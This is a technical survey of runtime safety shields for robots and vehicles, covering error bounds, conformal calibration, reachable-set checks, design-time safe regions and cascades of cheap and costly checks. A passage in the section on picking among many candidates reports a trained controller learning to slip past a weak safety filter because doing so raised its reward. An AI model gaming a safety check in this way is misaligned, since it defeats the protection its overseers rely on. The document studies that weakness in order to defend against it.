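Suppose engineers can show that a cheap model's predicted position is never off by more than *e*. If the predicted path stays more than *e* away from every obstacle, the real machine cannot touch one, because

true clearance ≥ predicted clearance − *e* > 0.

A check that requires clearance greater than *e* is therefore sound, no matter how crude its model is, as long as the bound holds along the whole path and the obstacles are where the map shows them.

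The same reasoning works for other measures of safety. If a safety function *h* changes by at most *L* for each unit of error in the state, the shield can require the predicted *h* to exceed *Le*. Kwon and colleagues require more than 2*Le*, because they allow for one error in the robot's predicted state and another in its predicted surroundings.

Larger margins cause more false alarms. With *e* at just 1 centimetre, the shield would reject the example proposal, which is safe. Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid robot give an idea of how much extra caution can reduce performance. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed without entering protected areas. Its speed command passed through the simplified filter described above, where a lower gain makes the robot keep further away or approach more slowly.

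| Filter | Runs without a violation | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |

Reducing the gain from 1 to 0.1 prevented a violation in about one more run in 400 and lowered the score by nearly 8 per cent. Reducing it to zero lowered the score further without preventing any more violations. Zhang and colleagues' learned filter also reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent, with a score of 2,365, so the crude model caused most of the loss in score. However, their filter has no formal guarantee.

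### FaSTrack: computing the bound in advance

*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute *e* for a pair of models. A planner uses the simpler model to make a plan, and a tracking controller steers the machine along it. The fuller model represents the machine. The bound *e* is the greatest possible distance between the machine and the plan.

To find this bound, Chen and colleagues set up a pursuit game. The fuller model chases the simple one, which moves to get as far away as possible, while wind and other disturbances, within stated limits, push in the worst direction. Let *r* be the state of the fuller model relative to the simple one, and let *l*(*r*) measure the distance between them. The solution is a function *V*(*r*), the largest value that *l* ever reaches from a start at *r* if both sides play optimally. The smallest value of *V* gives the tightest bound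 that the controller can maintain.

In their car example, the fuller model has five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), while the simple one has only position and heading and moves at a constant speed. With *l* as the squared distance, the smallest value of *V* was about 0.004, giving a bound of about 0.065 in the example's units of length. The computation took about 23 hours on a desktop computer, and Chen and colleagues say that five variables is about the limit for this method of solving the game. But the result does not depend on the obstacles' positions, so engineers need to compute it only once for each pair of models. At run time, the program enlarges each obstacle by 0.065 and plans with the simple model, which took about 66 milliseconds per step, plus another 2 milliseconds to find the tracking command.

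The machine may use any controller inside the bound, but at the edge it must apply the tracking command from the game, or the bound no longer holds. Chen and colleagues also do not account for the delay between control steps, during which a real machine could drift across the edge before the controller acts.

The bound is cautious because it allows for a plan that tries to shake off its pursuer, which real planners have no reason to do. In the car simulation, the error stayed below 0.05 whenever the optimal tracking controller was in use. Enlarging the obstacles by 0.065 closes every gap narrower than 0.13, although 0.10 would have been enough on that run. A bigger simplification costs more. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, following a model that can change its velocity instantly, the bound was about 0.9 metres, so the planner must reject gaps narrower than about 1.8 metres. (A machine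 could carry several planners with different bounds and switch between them.)

### Conformal calibration

If the game is too large to solve, engineers can measure the error. *Conformal calibration* turns a set of measured errors into a margin that is large enough with a stated probability, without assuming any particular shape for the errors' distribution.

For the example vehicle, engineers could run both the cheap check and a costly simulation in 199 situations. Each time, they record how far the cheap check overestimated the clearance, or zero if it underestimated it. They then sort the 199 values. For *n* values and an error target *α*, the margin is the value with rank

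⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 values and a target of 5 per cent, this is the 190th smallest. If it is 3 centimetres, the cheap check must from then on predict more than 3 centimetres of clearance before the shield accepts an action.

This is because a new situation adds a 200th value, which is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 if nothing distinguishes it from the others. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. By the same argument, a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 runs, and a target of one in a billion would need about a billion.

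The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new value is called *exchangeability*. It means that the values would be just as probable in any other order. Successive moments of one drive do not satisfy it, because each state depends on the one before. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, avoid this problem in their calibration data by taking one randomly chosen state from each run. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead uses the worst error of each run as a single value, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The resulting guarantee is also more useful, because it covers whole runs. A vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second with a 5 per cent target for each decision would exceed its margin about once a second, whereas with a 5 per cent target for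 whole runs, 95 per cent of runs would never exceed it.

The guarantee is an average over states, so it may not hold in a particular one. If 95 per cent of states are easy and 5 per cent are hard, a margin can be large enough in every easy state and too small in every hard one, and still meet its target. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For sets of 199 runs, the formula that Tabbara and colleagues give implies that the true coverage varies from set to set around 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

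The miss rate, which is the share of unsafe actions that the shield accepts, can be much higher than the target *α*. The shield can accept an unsafe action only if the error exceeds the margin, which happens in at most a share *α* of all proposals. If a share *p* of proposals is unsafe, the miss rate is therefore at most *α*/*p*. When 1 per cent of proposals are unsafe, a 5 per cent target sets no limit on the miss rate. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the designer would need a target of 0.1 per cent and at least 999 calibration runs.

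### Margins that adapt while the machine runs

*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the margin after every step. It keeps a working target *α*<sub>t</sub> and updates it by

*α*<sub>t+1</sub> = *α*<sub>t</sub> + *λ*(*α* − err<sub>t</sub>),

where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the speed of adjustment. The next margin is the matching quantile of the errors so far. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.05, each failure lowers the working target by 0.04, which makes the margin larger, and each success raises it by 0.01.

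After *T* steps, the share of failures differs from *α* by at most

(max(*α*, 1 − *α*) + *λ*) / (*Tλ*),

or about 3 percentage points after 600 steps with these settings. This holds whatever produces the errors, so it does not need exchangeability. But it limits only the average, and the failures may all come together. In an extreme case, 500 steps without a failure would raise the working target to 5.2, and it would then take about 105 failures in a row before the margin began to grow.

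*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses these settings in a filter called ACoFi. A neural network estimates the safety value of each proposed action from camera images. After the next image arrives, the program computes an updated value and treats any overestimate as the error. If the estimate minus the margin is too low, a learned safe policy takes over.

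ACoFi was tested on a simulated car whose task controller ignored obstacles. A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value fell below 0.1. When the car behaved as it had in training, runs of about 600 steps averaged 15.0 unsafe steps without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold and 0.0 with ACoFi. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4.

In a harder task with 1,000 steps per run, unsafe steps fell from 287 without a filter to 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at a 10 per cent target. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Huriot and colleagues call the trade-off positive because ACoFi stays close to the fixed threshold, but both filters cut the number of goals reached by more than 80 per cent.

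They also call their guarantee "soft". It limits how often, in the long run, the learned safety value falls below its predicted lower limit. It does not directly limit collisions, because the program never checks whether the learned value was right.

Cao and Bansal (2026) object in *When World Models Lie* that if the network learned its safety values from a faulty model, ACoFi's error signal may show only that the values are consistent with that model. Their program instead measures error by predicting a compressed description of the next camera image and comparing it with the description it computes when the image arrives. It uses the distance between the two to set a radius, then bases its decision on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius of its next prediction. At the start, when it has little data, it uses the largest radius the designer allows.

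The paper's test car used a model learned without a slippery zone, then drove through one that made it move 1.5 times as fast. In the example run shown, ACoFi and two other filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of these three uses disagreement among several predictions as its warning signal, but the predictions agreed and were all wrong. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the paper's own filter steered away in time.

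Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The limit holds with a chosen probability, and only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Like ACoFi's guarantee, it applies to errors and does not prove that the car avoids obstacles.

### Inferring friction and other hidden parameters

A larger margin is a crude way to allow for a slippery floor. If the vehicle can detect that its braking has fallen to 0.9, it can predict the correct stopping distance and keep its usual margin.

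Kwon and colleagues do this with a set of neural networks, *g*₁ to *g*<sub>k</sub>, that they train in advance on varied conditions. The predicted next state is a weighted sum,

*b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *b*<sub>k</sub>*g*<sub>k</sub>(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the state and *a* the action. As the robot moves, the program finds the weights that best fit its recent movements. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it needs no retraining. An adaptive conformal margin covers the remaining prediction error.

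They tested the shield on two simulated robots with four tasks each. During training, they drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from a range of 0.3 to 1.7. For the final test, they used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield balanced task score and violations better than six other methods, even though only those methods received the true parameter values. The shield increased the average running time of an episode by 5 to 45 per cent.

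Their theorem limits the long-run rate of violations to

*δ* + *ε̄*(1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, 2 per cent in the experiments. The second term allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. Since *ε̄* can be anything from 0 to 1, the limit is informative only if safe actions are nearly always available. The theorem also assumes that the margin really does achieve its target at each step, which adaptive calibration promises only on average.

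### If conditions change

Calibration may become inaccurate if the floor changes. Adaptive margins and inferred parameters are the main ways to handle this, but both need evidence of the change, which may come late.

If the example vehicle's braking falls from 1 to 0.9 metres per second squared, its stopping distance grows by 21 centimetres. But after one 50-millisecond step of full braking, its speed is only 0.005 metres per second higher than predicted, and its position is off by about a tenth of a millimetre. If the vehicle isn't braking, there is no error to observe. Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was easier to detect because it changed the car's motion at every step. A designer can reduce the danger by testing the brakes occasionally, or by assuming the worst plausible friction until the machine has measured it.

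Changing the margin also changes when the safe policy takes over, so the machine visits different states from those in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues therefore calibrate twice. They first set the margin, then run the complete system with that margin from new starting points and record how close each run comes to failure. From these records, they use a second conformal calculation to derive a guarantee for future runs, provided those runs start from the same distribution and the surroundings behave the same way. Engineers would have to repeat the second stage after retraining the controller.

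Some designs rely on similarity without such a test. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates its error bounds on expert demonstrations, on the assumption that the planner will meet similar situations. The same demonstrations were used to train the model. Conformal calibration normally requires data held back from training, because a model's errors on its own training data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. The error targets were also loose, at 10 per cent for two of the tasks and 40 per cent for one involving a rope.

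### Picking the best of many candidates

Calibration can fail even if the surroundings don't change. Suppose a controller generates 20 candidate actions, scores them with a model that needs little computation, and proposes the one with the highest score. An action can score highly because it is safe or because the model overestimates its safety, so the model tends to overestimate the safety of the proposed action more than that of a candidate chosen at random. If all 20 have the same true clearance, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the model will overestimate the proposed action's clearance by 1.9 centimetres on average.

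A margin that is right for single actions can therefore be far too small for an action selected from many candidates. Suppose that all 20 candidates are unsafe and the check has a 5 per cent chance of accepting each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A shield that tries actions in the controller's ranked order until a check accepts one has the same weakness.

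Training can make this worse, because a controller will learn to get past the check if doing so increases its reward. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward was highest when the mass was outside its permitted range. The controller trained behind the filter with a gain of 3 moved the mass out of that range in every run and scored −187, while the best possible safe controller scored −219. That filter was easy to get past, so the result doesn't show how well a controller could find subtler errors.

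A proven bound avoids the problem. FaSTrack's bound holds for every plan the simple model can produce, including the one most likely to exploit the difference between the models.

Engineers can calibrate a statistical margin by repeatedly running the whole selection procedure and recording the error only for the action it chooses. Tabbara and colleagues' second stage has this effect. One version of their filter has several value functions and lets the task controller continue if any of them still predicts safety after its margin is subtracted. This rule favours the most optimistic function, but the second stage tests the complete filter, including that choice.

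Another option is to divide the error target among the candidates. With a 5 per cent target and 20 candidates, each gets 0.25 per cent. This works even if the errors are not independent, but it requires at least 399 calibration runs and a larger margin, which causes more false alarms.

Zhong and colleagues limit what the selection can affect. Their learned model only ranks actions, and a separate shield with fixed rules about geometry and motion decides which ones are allowed. If the learned model is too optimistic, the robot may choose a poor action, but never one that breaks the shield's rules. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points compared with the shield alone. The shield is only a partial answer, because it also relies on a model, and the ranking may favour actions for which that model is wrong. Their guarantee does not cover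 unmodelled loads, sensor blind spots or non-rigid obstacles.

The same objection applies to Kwon and colleagues' shield, which samples several actions and picks at random from those that its own model scores highest. Its margin is based on errors on actions that the robot carried out, so the data include some of these high-scoring picks. But the shield skips the full check when the robot is far from danger, which was at least 70 per cent of the time in their tests. If the margin also uses errors from those steps, they could hide larger errors on the high-scoring picks.

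### Agreement with the simulator and with the world

Calibrating a cheap check against a costly simulation measures only the difference between the two, so the designer also needs to know how far the simulation can be from reality. If the cheap prediction is within 3 centimetres of the simulation, and the simulation is within 5 centimetres of reality, the margin has to be 8 centimetres. If each figure holds with 95 per cent probability, the total holds with at least 90 per cent probability.

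The second figure is hard to get because engineers need to know what really happened. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* assumes that they can measure the machine's full state during calibration, though the machine cannot do so in use. That may be possible in a laboratory with external cameras. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), on robots that handle rope and other flexible objects, notes that the true errors are usually unavailable on real hardware, so it compares each prediction with what the robot's perception system reports next and uses the camera's specifications to bound the measurement error.

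This catches a model that predicts the rope's movement badly, but not a mistake shared by prediction and perception. If the example vehicle's sensors cannot detect a glass door, the cheap check and the costly simulation will both predict a clear path. The recorded difference between them will be close to zero, which will push calibration toward a smaller margin.

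## Refining one check until the deadline

A check that predicts a single path relies on a margin for error, but a check can instead compute a region that contains every path the model allows. The first version may be far too large, but the program can keep tightening it while time remains. A check that produces a usable answer early and then improves it is called an *anytime check*.

### Reachable sets

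The *reachable set* contains every state the machine could be in at some time within a chosen horizon. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares reachability analysis with simulation. Each simulation follows one starting state and one sequence of disturbances to the end, so covering every possibility would take infinitely many simulations. Reachability analysis moves all the possible states forward together, one time step at a time.

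Programs can rarely compute the exact set of states the system can reach, so they compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that certainly contains it, often made of boxes. Each box covers one time step and gives the lowest and highest value of every state variable during that step. If no box touches an obstacle, no path the model allows can hit one, and the check accepts the action. If a box touches an obstacle, the action may be unsafe or the boxes may be too coarse, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

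*Face lifting* is one way to compute the boxes. The program finds the fastest rate at which any state near a face of the box could move outwards, then moves that face out by the rate multiplied by the length of the time step.

Suppose the example vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 52 centimetres away, and its controller proposes full braking for the next second, which would stop the vehicle after 50 centimetres. With steps of 100 milliseconds, the front face of the box advances at 1 metre per second for the whole first step, although the vehicle slows to 0.9 metres per second during it. In each later step, the face likewise advances at the speed the vehicle had when the step began. By the end, the face has advanced 55 centimetres, so the last boxes touch the wall.

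By contrast, the coarse simulator in the earlier stopping-distance example underestimated how far the vehicle would travel. A long time step can therefore cause a miss in an ordinary simulation but only false alarms in a reachable set.

### Starting again with a smaller step

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, introduced an algorithm that computes these sets while the machine runs. Musau and colleagues use it to check the actions of a small car, in the following steps:

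1. Set the time step to one tenth of the horizon.
2. Compute the boxes for the whole horizon and check them against the obstacles.
3. Estimate how long another round would take with half the time step.
4. If that round fits into the remaining time, halve the step and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each round has twice as many time steps as the last, so it takes about twice as long. If the first round takes 1 millisecond of the example vehicle's 25-millisecond budget, the braking proposal gives these results:

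| Round | Time step | Time for this round | Total time | Furthest point in any box | Wall at 52 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms | 55.0 cm | Touches |
| 2 | 50 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 52.5 cm | Touches |
| 3 | 25 ms | 4 ms | 7 ms | 51.3 cm | Clear |
| 4 | 12.5 ms | 8 ms | 15 ms | 50.6 cm | Clear |

A fifth round would take 16 milliseconds, but only 10 milliseconds remain. If the wall were 50.5 centimetres away, the proposal would still be safe, but the check would run out of time before it could show this.

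Although each round starts from scratch, all the earlier rounds together take slightly less time than the last one. The last round always gets more than a quarter of the budget, so its time step is less than four times as long as the shortest one the program could have used by spending the whole budget on a single round. To choose that shortest step, the designer would have to know in advance how long the computation takes from the current state.

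A program can save some time by checking for obstacles as it computes the boxes. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) does this in a version of the method for groups of machines. If a box touches an obstacle, the current round can no longer accept the action, so the program could stop that round and start a finer one.

### Completed and unfinished rounds

Let *R* be the true reachable set and *B*<sub>h</sub> the set of boxes that a completed round computes with time step *h*. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* states as a lemma that the computed set contains every possible trajectory, so

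*R* ⊆ *B*<sub>h</sub>

for every *h*. If *B*<sub>h</sub> touches no obstacle, then neither does *R*. In the table, the third round settles the question, and the shield could accept the proposal after 7 milliseconds. A finer round cannot overturn this result. Even if one of its boxes touched the wall, the third round would still have shown that no real path does.

An unfinished round gives no such assurance. Suppose the deadline interrupts the fourth round after 30 of its 80 boxes. Those 30 cover only the first 375 milliseconds and reach 31 centimetres from the start. None touches the wall, but none would touch a wall 40 centimetres away either, and the vehicle would hit that one. The program must therefore discard the unfinished round and use the completed ones. If no round is complete, the shield must reject the action.

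An anytime check is therefore useful only if its first round finishes in time. According to *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, earlier versions of the algorithm lacked the upper limit on worst-case running time that many safety-critical systems require. The paper shows that a single factor determines both the precision of the result and the maximum number of times the main loop runs. A program could use this to choose a precision that is certain to fit in the time left.

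On an Infineon XMC4500, a small embedded processor, the smallest worst-case limit was 32.861 milliseconds. If the example vehicle had the same limit, its 25-millisecond budget would be too short to guarantee even one completed round.

### Errors that smaller steps cannot remove

Smaller time steps do not always tighten the boxes enough. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) emphasise the *wrapping effect*, the extra space that a program adds whenever it encloses a tilted or curved set in a simpler shape. The next step starts from the enlarged shape, so the excess builds up.

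A mass on a spring without friction shows how bad this can be. With suitable units, its position and velocity trace a circle. If the sensors give a range for each, the possible states form a square, which rotates without changing size. An upright box around the tilted square includes corners that the mass can never reach, but the program carries them forward as if they were reachable.

After one full swing, the true set is the original square again. But if the program draws a new box eight times per swing, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square. With very short steps, it is about 535 times as wide. (If the starting state is known exactly, this problem disappears as the steps shrink.)

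More flexible shapes reduce the excess. For example, a *Taylor model* describes the set by a polynomial plus a range for the remaining error, so it can follow a curve, but it takes more computation. Jäger and colleagues report that accurate methods for nonlinear machines are usually too slow to run in real time, so engineers mostly use them at design time.

### The one-tenth-scale car

The algorithm was meant for Simplex systems, in which a trusted backup takes over from an untrusted controller. Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016), in a journal article with the same title as the original paper, applied it to a pendulum balanced upright with limited motor force. They report that the region in which they could verify recovery was more than twice as large as with an earlier approach. They also ran the algorithm on ARM and AVR embedded processors, and describe this as the first real-time computation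 of its kind on such hardware.

Musau and colleagues applied this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car travelling at up to 1.5 metres per second. The car acted every 50 milliseconds, and the check had 25 milliseconds of that time to examine the next second of motion. They tested three controllers with the same check.

*Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) reuses the algorithm and describes the program as a self-contained C package, without recursion or memory structures that grow as it runs. This design makes it easier to run on small processors.

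The reachable set alone doesn't establish that the car is safe. The car had no real-time operating system, so other software could interrupt the check at any moment and make its estimate of the next round's running time wrong. The backup controller was also unverified, so even if the check correctly rejected an action, the shield could hand the car to a backup that crashed it.

The check also assumes that the car holds the proposed action for the whole second, although the controller will choose a new one after 50 milliseconds. This can cause false alarms. In the earlier example, the car could safely accelerate for 50 milliseconds towards a wall 2 metres away. If it accelerated for a full second, it would travel 2.4 metres and hit the wall, so the check would reject this safe proposal however small its boxes were.

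The same assumption can cause misses at higher speeds, because a horizon long enough for a slow test car may be too short for a faster one. At 3 metres per second, with a wall 4 metres away, a proposal to coast would pass because the vehicle would cover only 3 metres in the next second, even though it needs 4.5 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle would coast 1.5 metres and could stop in about another 1.1 metres, so accepting the proposal would leave enough room.

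*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a check without this weakness. Like model predictive shielding, it assumes that the proposed controller acts for only one control period and the backup acts from then on, but it computes a reachable set instead of simulating a single path. It would accept the proposal to accelerate and reject the proposal to coast. If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can recover, it will always remain in such a state.

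This stronger result requires a verified backup and a horizon that covers the whole recovery. In the acceleration example, the vehicle takes almost two seconds to stop after its first step, so each round needs about twice as many boxes as with a one-second horizon. In Abdi and colleagues' design, the backup also writes its command to the output buffer before the check starts, so a safe command is already there if the check runs late.

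### Regions prepared at design time

Jäger and colleagues avoid the deadline problem by doing the reachability analysis in advance. Their robot delivers parcels along pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Two variables describe its error: its sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path's direction. The backup is a standard controller that steers towards a point further along the path and slows down in bends.

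The analysis has two stages:

- The program first finds an ellipse of small errors from which the backup always brings the robot back to the path, whatever the curvature within the design range.
- It then divides the curvature range into narrow bands and the possible errors into cells. For each cell and band, it computes 3.5 seconds of motion under the backup. If the reachable set stays within 1 metre of the path and at some moment lies entirely inside the ellipse, the cell is safe. Otherwise the program splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size.

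In the second stage, the program refines its answer much as the online algorithm does, but it has no deadline, so it has time to use Taylor models.

While the robot drives, the shield predicts the error that the proposed action would lead to and estimates the range of curvatures ahead. The state must be safe for every band that overlaps this range. If *A*<sub>k</sub> is the safe region for band *k* and *I* is the list of overlapping bands, the region in force is

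*A*<sub>runtime</sub> = the intersection of *A*<sub>k</sub> for all *k* in *I*.

With fewer bands on the list, the region stays the same or grows. On a gentle stretch of path, the shield doesn't have to reject an action that would be dangerous only in a sharp bend.

Jäger and colleagues prepare regions for two backups, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The shield accepts an action if either backup could recover from the result. In simulations that deliberately reversed the steering for three seconds, the robot drifted 0.44 metres on average before the shield with both backups intervened. With each backup alone, the averages were 0.41 and 0.39 metres. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 1,000 runs of each version.

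An earlier design by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, returns control a fixed time after the backup takes over. The newer design returns control once the error has shrunk enough to lie inside the ellipse.

### From the model to the pavement

In those simulations, the robot moved exactly as the model predicted, and predicting one control period ahead was enough. It was no longer enough in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, or on the physical robot. Jäger and colleagues therefore predicted further ahead, as if the robot would hold the proposed action for longer. The table combines their results for circular paths. The simulations used one curvature and one backup at a time, while the physical tests used three curvatures and also tried both backups together.

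| Prediction length | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, physical robot | Interventions, physical robot | Violations, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 250 ms | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 500 ms | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 750 ms | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

With a 50-millisecond prediction, the robot could stray more than 11 metres from its path, even though the limit was 1 metre and the analysis had certified every cell. The certificates applied only to a robot without wheel slip or motor delays. Predicting further ahead makes the shield intervene earlier, which leaves room for such errors. But Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial, and it doesn't restore the proof. They suggest adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the design-time model instead.

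All three violations with a 500-millisecond prediction happened with both backups in use. Jäger and colleagues trace them to direct switches to the faster backup during a recovery. In simulation, 500 milliseconds had appeared to be the best setting, so the simulator was fairly close to reality but slightly too optimistic.

They then used 600 milliseconds on an urban test track, with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The shield intervened about once per run, not counting activations at the start and end. Three runs are too few to show how often the shield would fail.

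The lookup also depends on the estimated curvature of the path ahead, which the program gets by fitting a circle to nearby points. On the physical robot, it used up to 30 points on each side. Using that many points smooths out noise but can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend, in which case the shield looks up the wrong regions and may accept an unsafe action. With only five points on each side, noise causes needless interventions.

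### Comparing the costs

The design-time analysis took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup, on a laptop that could run 22 threads at once. Jäger and colleagues considered 24 versions, which would take about 40 hours at that rate. On the robot's Intel Core i7 processor, each decision then took an average of 0.028 milliseconds. Musau and colleagues set aside 25 milliseconds for each check, almost 900 times as long, though on a different machine and for a different task.

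The longest of the robot's 81,749 recorded decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of its 50-millisecond control period. It took about 147 times as long as the average decision, and Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained why. The lookup still needs a timing analysis because 4.13 milliseconds is not a proven upper limit, and so does the anytime algorithm without a worst-case bound.

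The prepared regions also don't account for a pedestrian who steps within a metre of the path, so the robot could hit the pedestrian without leaving its safe region. A reachable set computed online can account for the pedestrian if at least one round of the computation finishes before the deadline.

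## Sending some actions on to a costlier check

Computing a reachable set online can use up most of the time budget, and many proposals are easy to judge without one. A shield can instead run a fast check on every proposal and a slower one on only some. A sequence in which one check's result decides whether the next check runs is called a *cascade*. The designer has to choose which proposals to send on to the slower check.

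### Three layouts

A check *flags* an action that it judges unsafe and *passes* one that it judges safe. Two checks can form a cascade in three ways:

- Send on flags. The shield accepts whatever the cheap check passes and runs the costly check on the rest. It rejects an action only if both checks flag it.
- Send on passes. The shield rejects whatever the cheap check flags and runs the costly check on the rest. It accepts an action only if both checks pass it.
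- Send on the middle. The cheap check gives a score instead of a verdict. The shield accepts actions that score as clearly safe, rejects those that score as clearly unsafe, and runs the costly check on those in between.

The first two layouts are routine in medicine. Laboratories confirm a positive HIV result with a further test, an example given in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022). In tuberculosis screening, a suspected patient whose sputum looks negative under the microscope can be given a genetic test. In computing, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones. The detector's first layer took little computation and discarded most of the candidates, so the heavier computation ran only on the few that might be real.

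The algorithm that halves its time step until the deadline also sends flagged actions on to a more demanding check, since a rejection only leads to another round with a finer time step. Zhong and colleagues instead send on the actions that pass. A filter that needs little computation discards motions that would, for example, exceed a joint limit, and their learned model predicts the consequences of the rest.

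### Error rates and running times

Let *m*₁, *f*₁ and *t*₁ be the miss rate, false-alarm rate and running time of the cheap check. Let *m*₂, *f*₂ and *t*₂ be the same quantities for the costly check, with *m*₂ and *f*₂ measured only on the actions that reach it. As before, *p* is the probability that a proposed action is unsafe.

If the shield sends on flags, an unsafe action can get through in two ways. Either the cheap check passes it, or the cheap check flags it and the costly check passes it. The shield rejects a safe action only if both checks flag it. This gives

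*M* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂,

*F* = *f*₁*f*₂,

mean time = *t*₁ + [*p*(1 − *m*₁) + (1 − *p*)*f*₁]*t*₂.

The square brackets contain the share of proposals that the shield sends on.

If the shield sends on passes, an unsafe action gets through only if both checks miss it, and either check can reject a safe one:

*M* = *m*₁*m*₂,

*F* = *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂,

mean time = *t*₁ + [*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*₁)]*t*₂.

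In both layouts the worst-case time is the sum of the two checks' worst-case times.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the example vehicle's proposals are unsafe. Its cheap check misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and flags 10 per cent of safe ones, in 1 millisecond. The costly check misses 2 per cent and flags 1 per cent, in 20 milliseconds. If the two checks make their errors independently, the formulas give these results:

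| Procedure | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Mean time | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 5% | 10% | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Costly check alone | 2% | 1% | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Send on flags | 6.9% | 0.1% | 3.17 ms | 21 ms |
| Send on passes | 0.1% | 10.9% | 18.83 ms | 21 ms |

Of the vehicle's 72,000 proposed actions an hour, 720 are unsafe. If the vehicle sends only the actions that the first check flags to the second check, it carries out about 50 unsafe actions and rejects 71 safe ones an hour. If it instead sends only the actions that the first check passes, it carries out less than one unsafe action an hour on average, but rejects a safe one about twice a second. The better choice depends on how the loss from a missed unsafe action compares with the loss from a needless fallback.

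A miss rate and a mean time must come from the same layout. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, report that an earlier version of their program calculated the mean time for sending on flagged actions but combined the verdicts as if it had sent on passed ones. In the vehicle's case, that mistake would give a miss rate of 0.1 per cent and a mean time of 3.17 milliseconds, a combination that neither layout can achieve.

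### Errors that the second check cannot correct

When the shield sends only flagged actions to the costly check, the cascade misses the 5 per cent of unsafe actions that the cheap check passes, plus any flagged ones that the costly check wrongly passes. When the shield sends on only passed actions, the costly check cannot reverse the cheap check's false alarms on 10 per cent of safe actions, and can only add more. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports this effect in a vision system for landing aircraft, where each extra monitor made the system safer but less often available.

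The cheap check should therefore favour the kind of error that the costly check can correct. Suppose the designer makes the vehicle's cheap check more cautious, so that it misses only 0.5 per cent of unsafe actions but flags 40 per cent of safe ones. If the shield sends flagged actions on to the costly check, the cascade now misses 2.5 per cent of unsafe actions and rejects 0.4 per cent of safe ones, and the mean time rises to 9.1 milliseconds.

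A sound cheap check is the extreme case, because it never passes an unsafe action. The shield can safely accept whatever a reachable-set check passes, so the cascade misses only the unsafe actions that the costly check misses. With Zhong and colleagues' joint-limit filter, it is the rejections that can be trusted. A motion that actually exceeds a joint limit is never usable, so the filter can discard it without sending it to the costly check.

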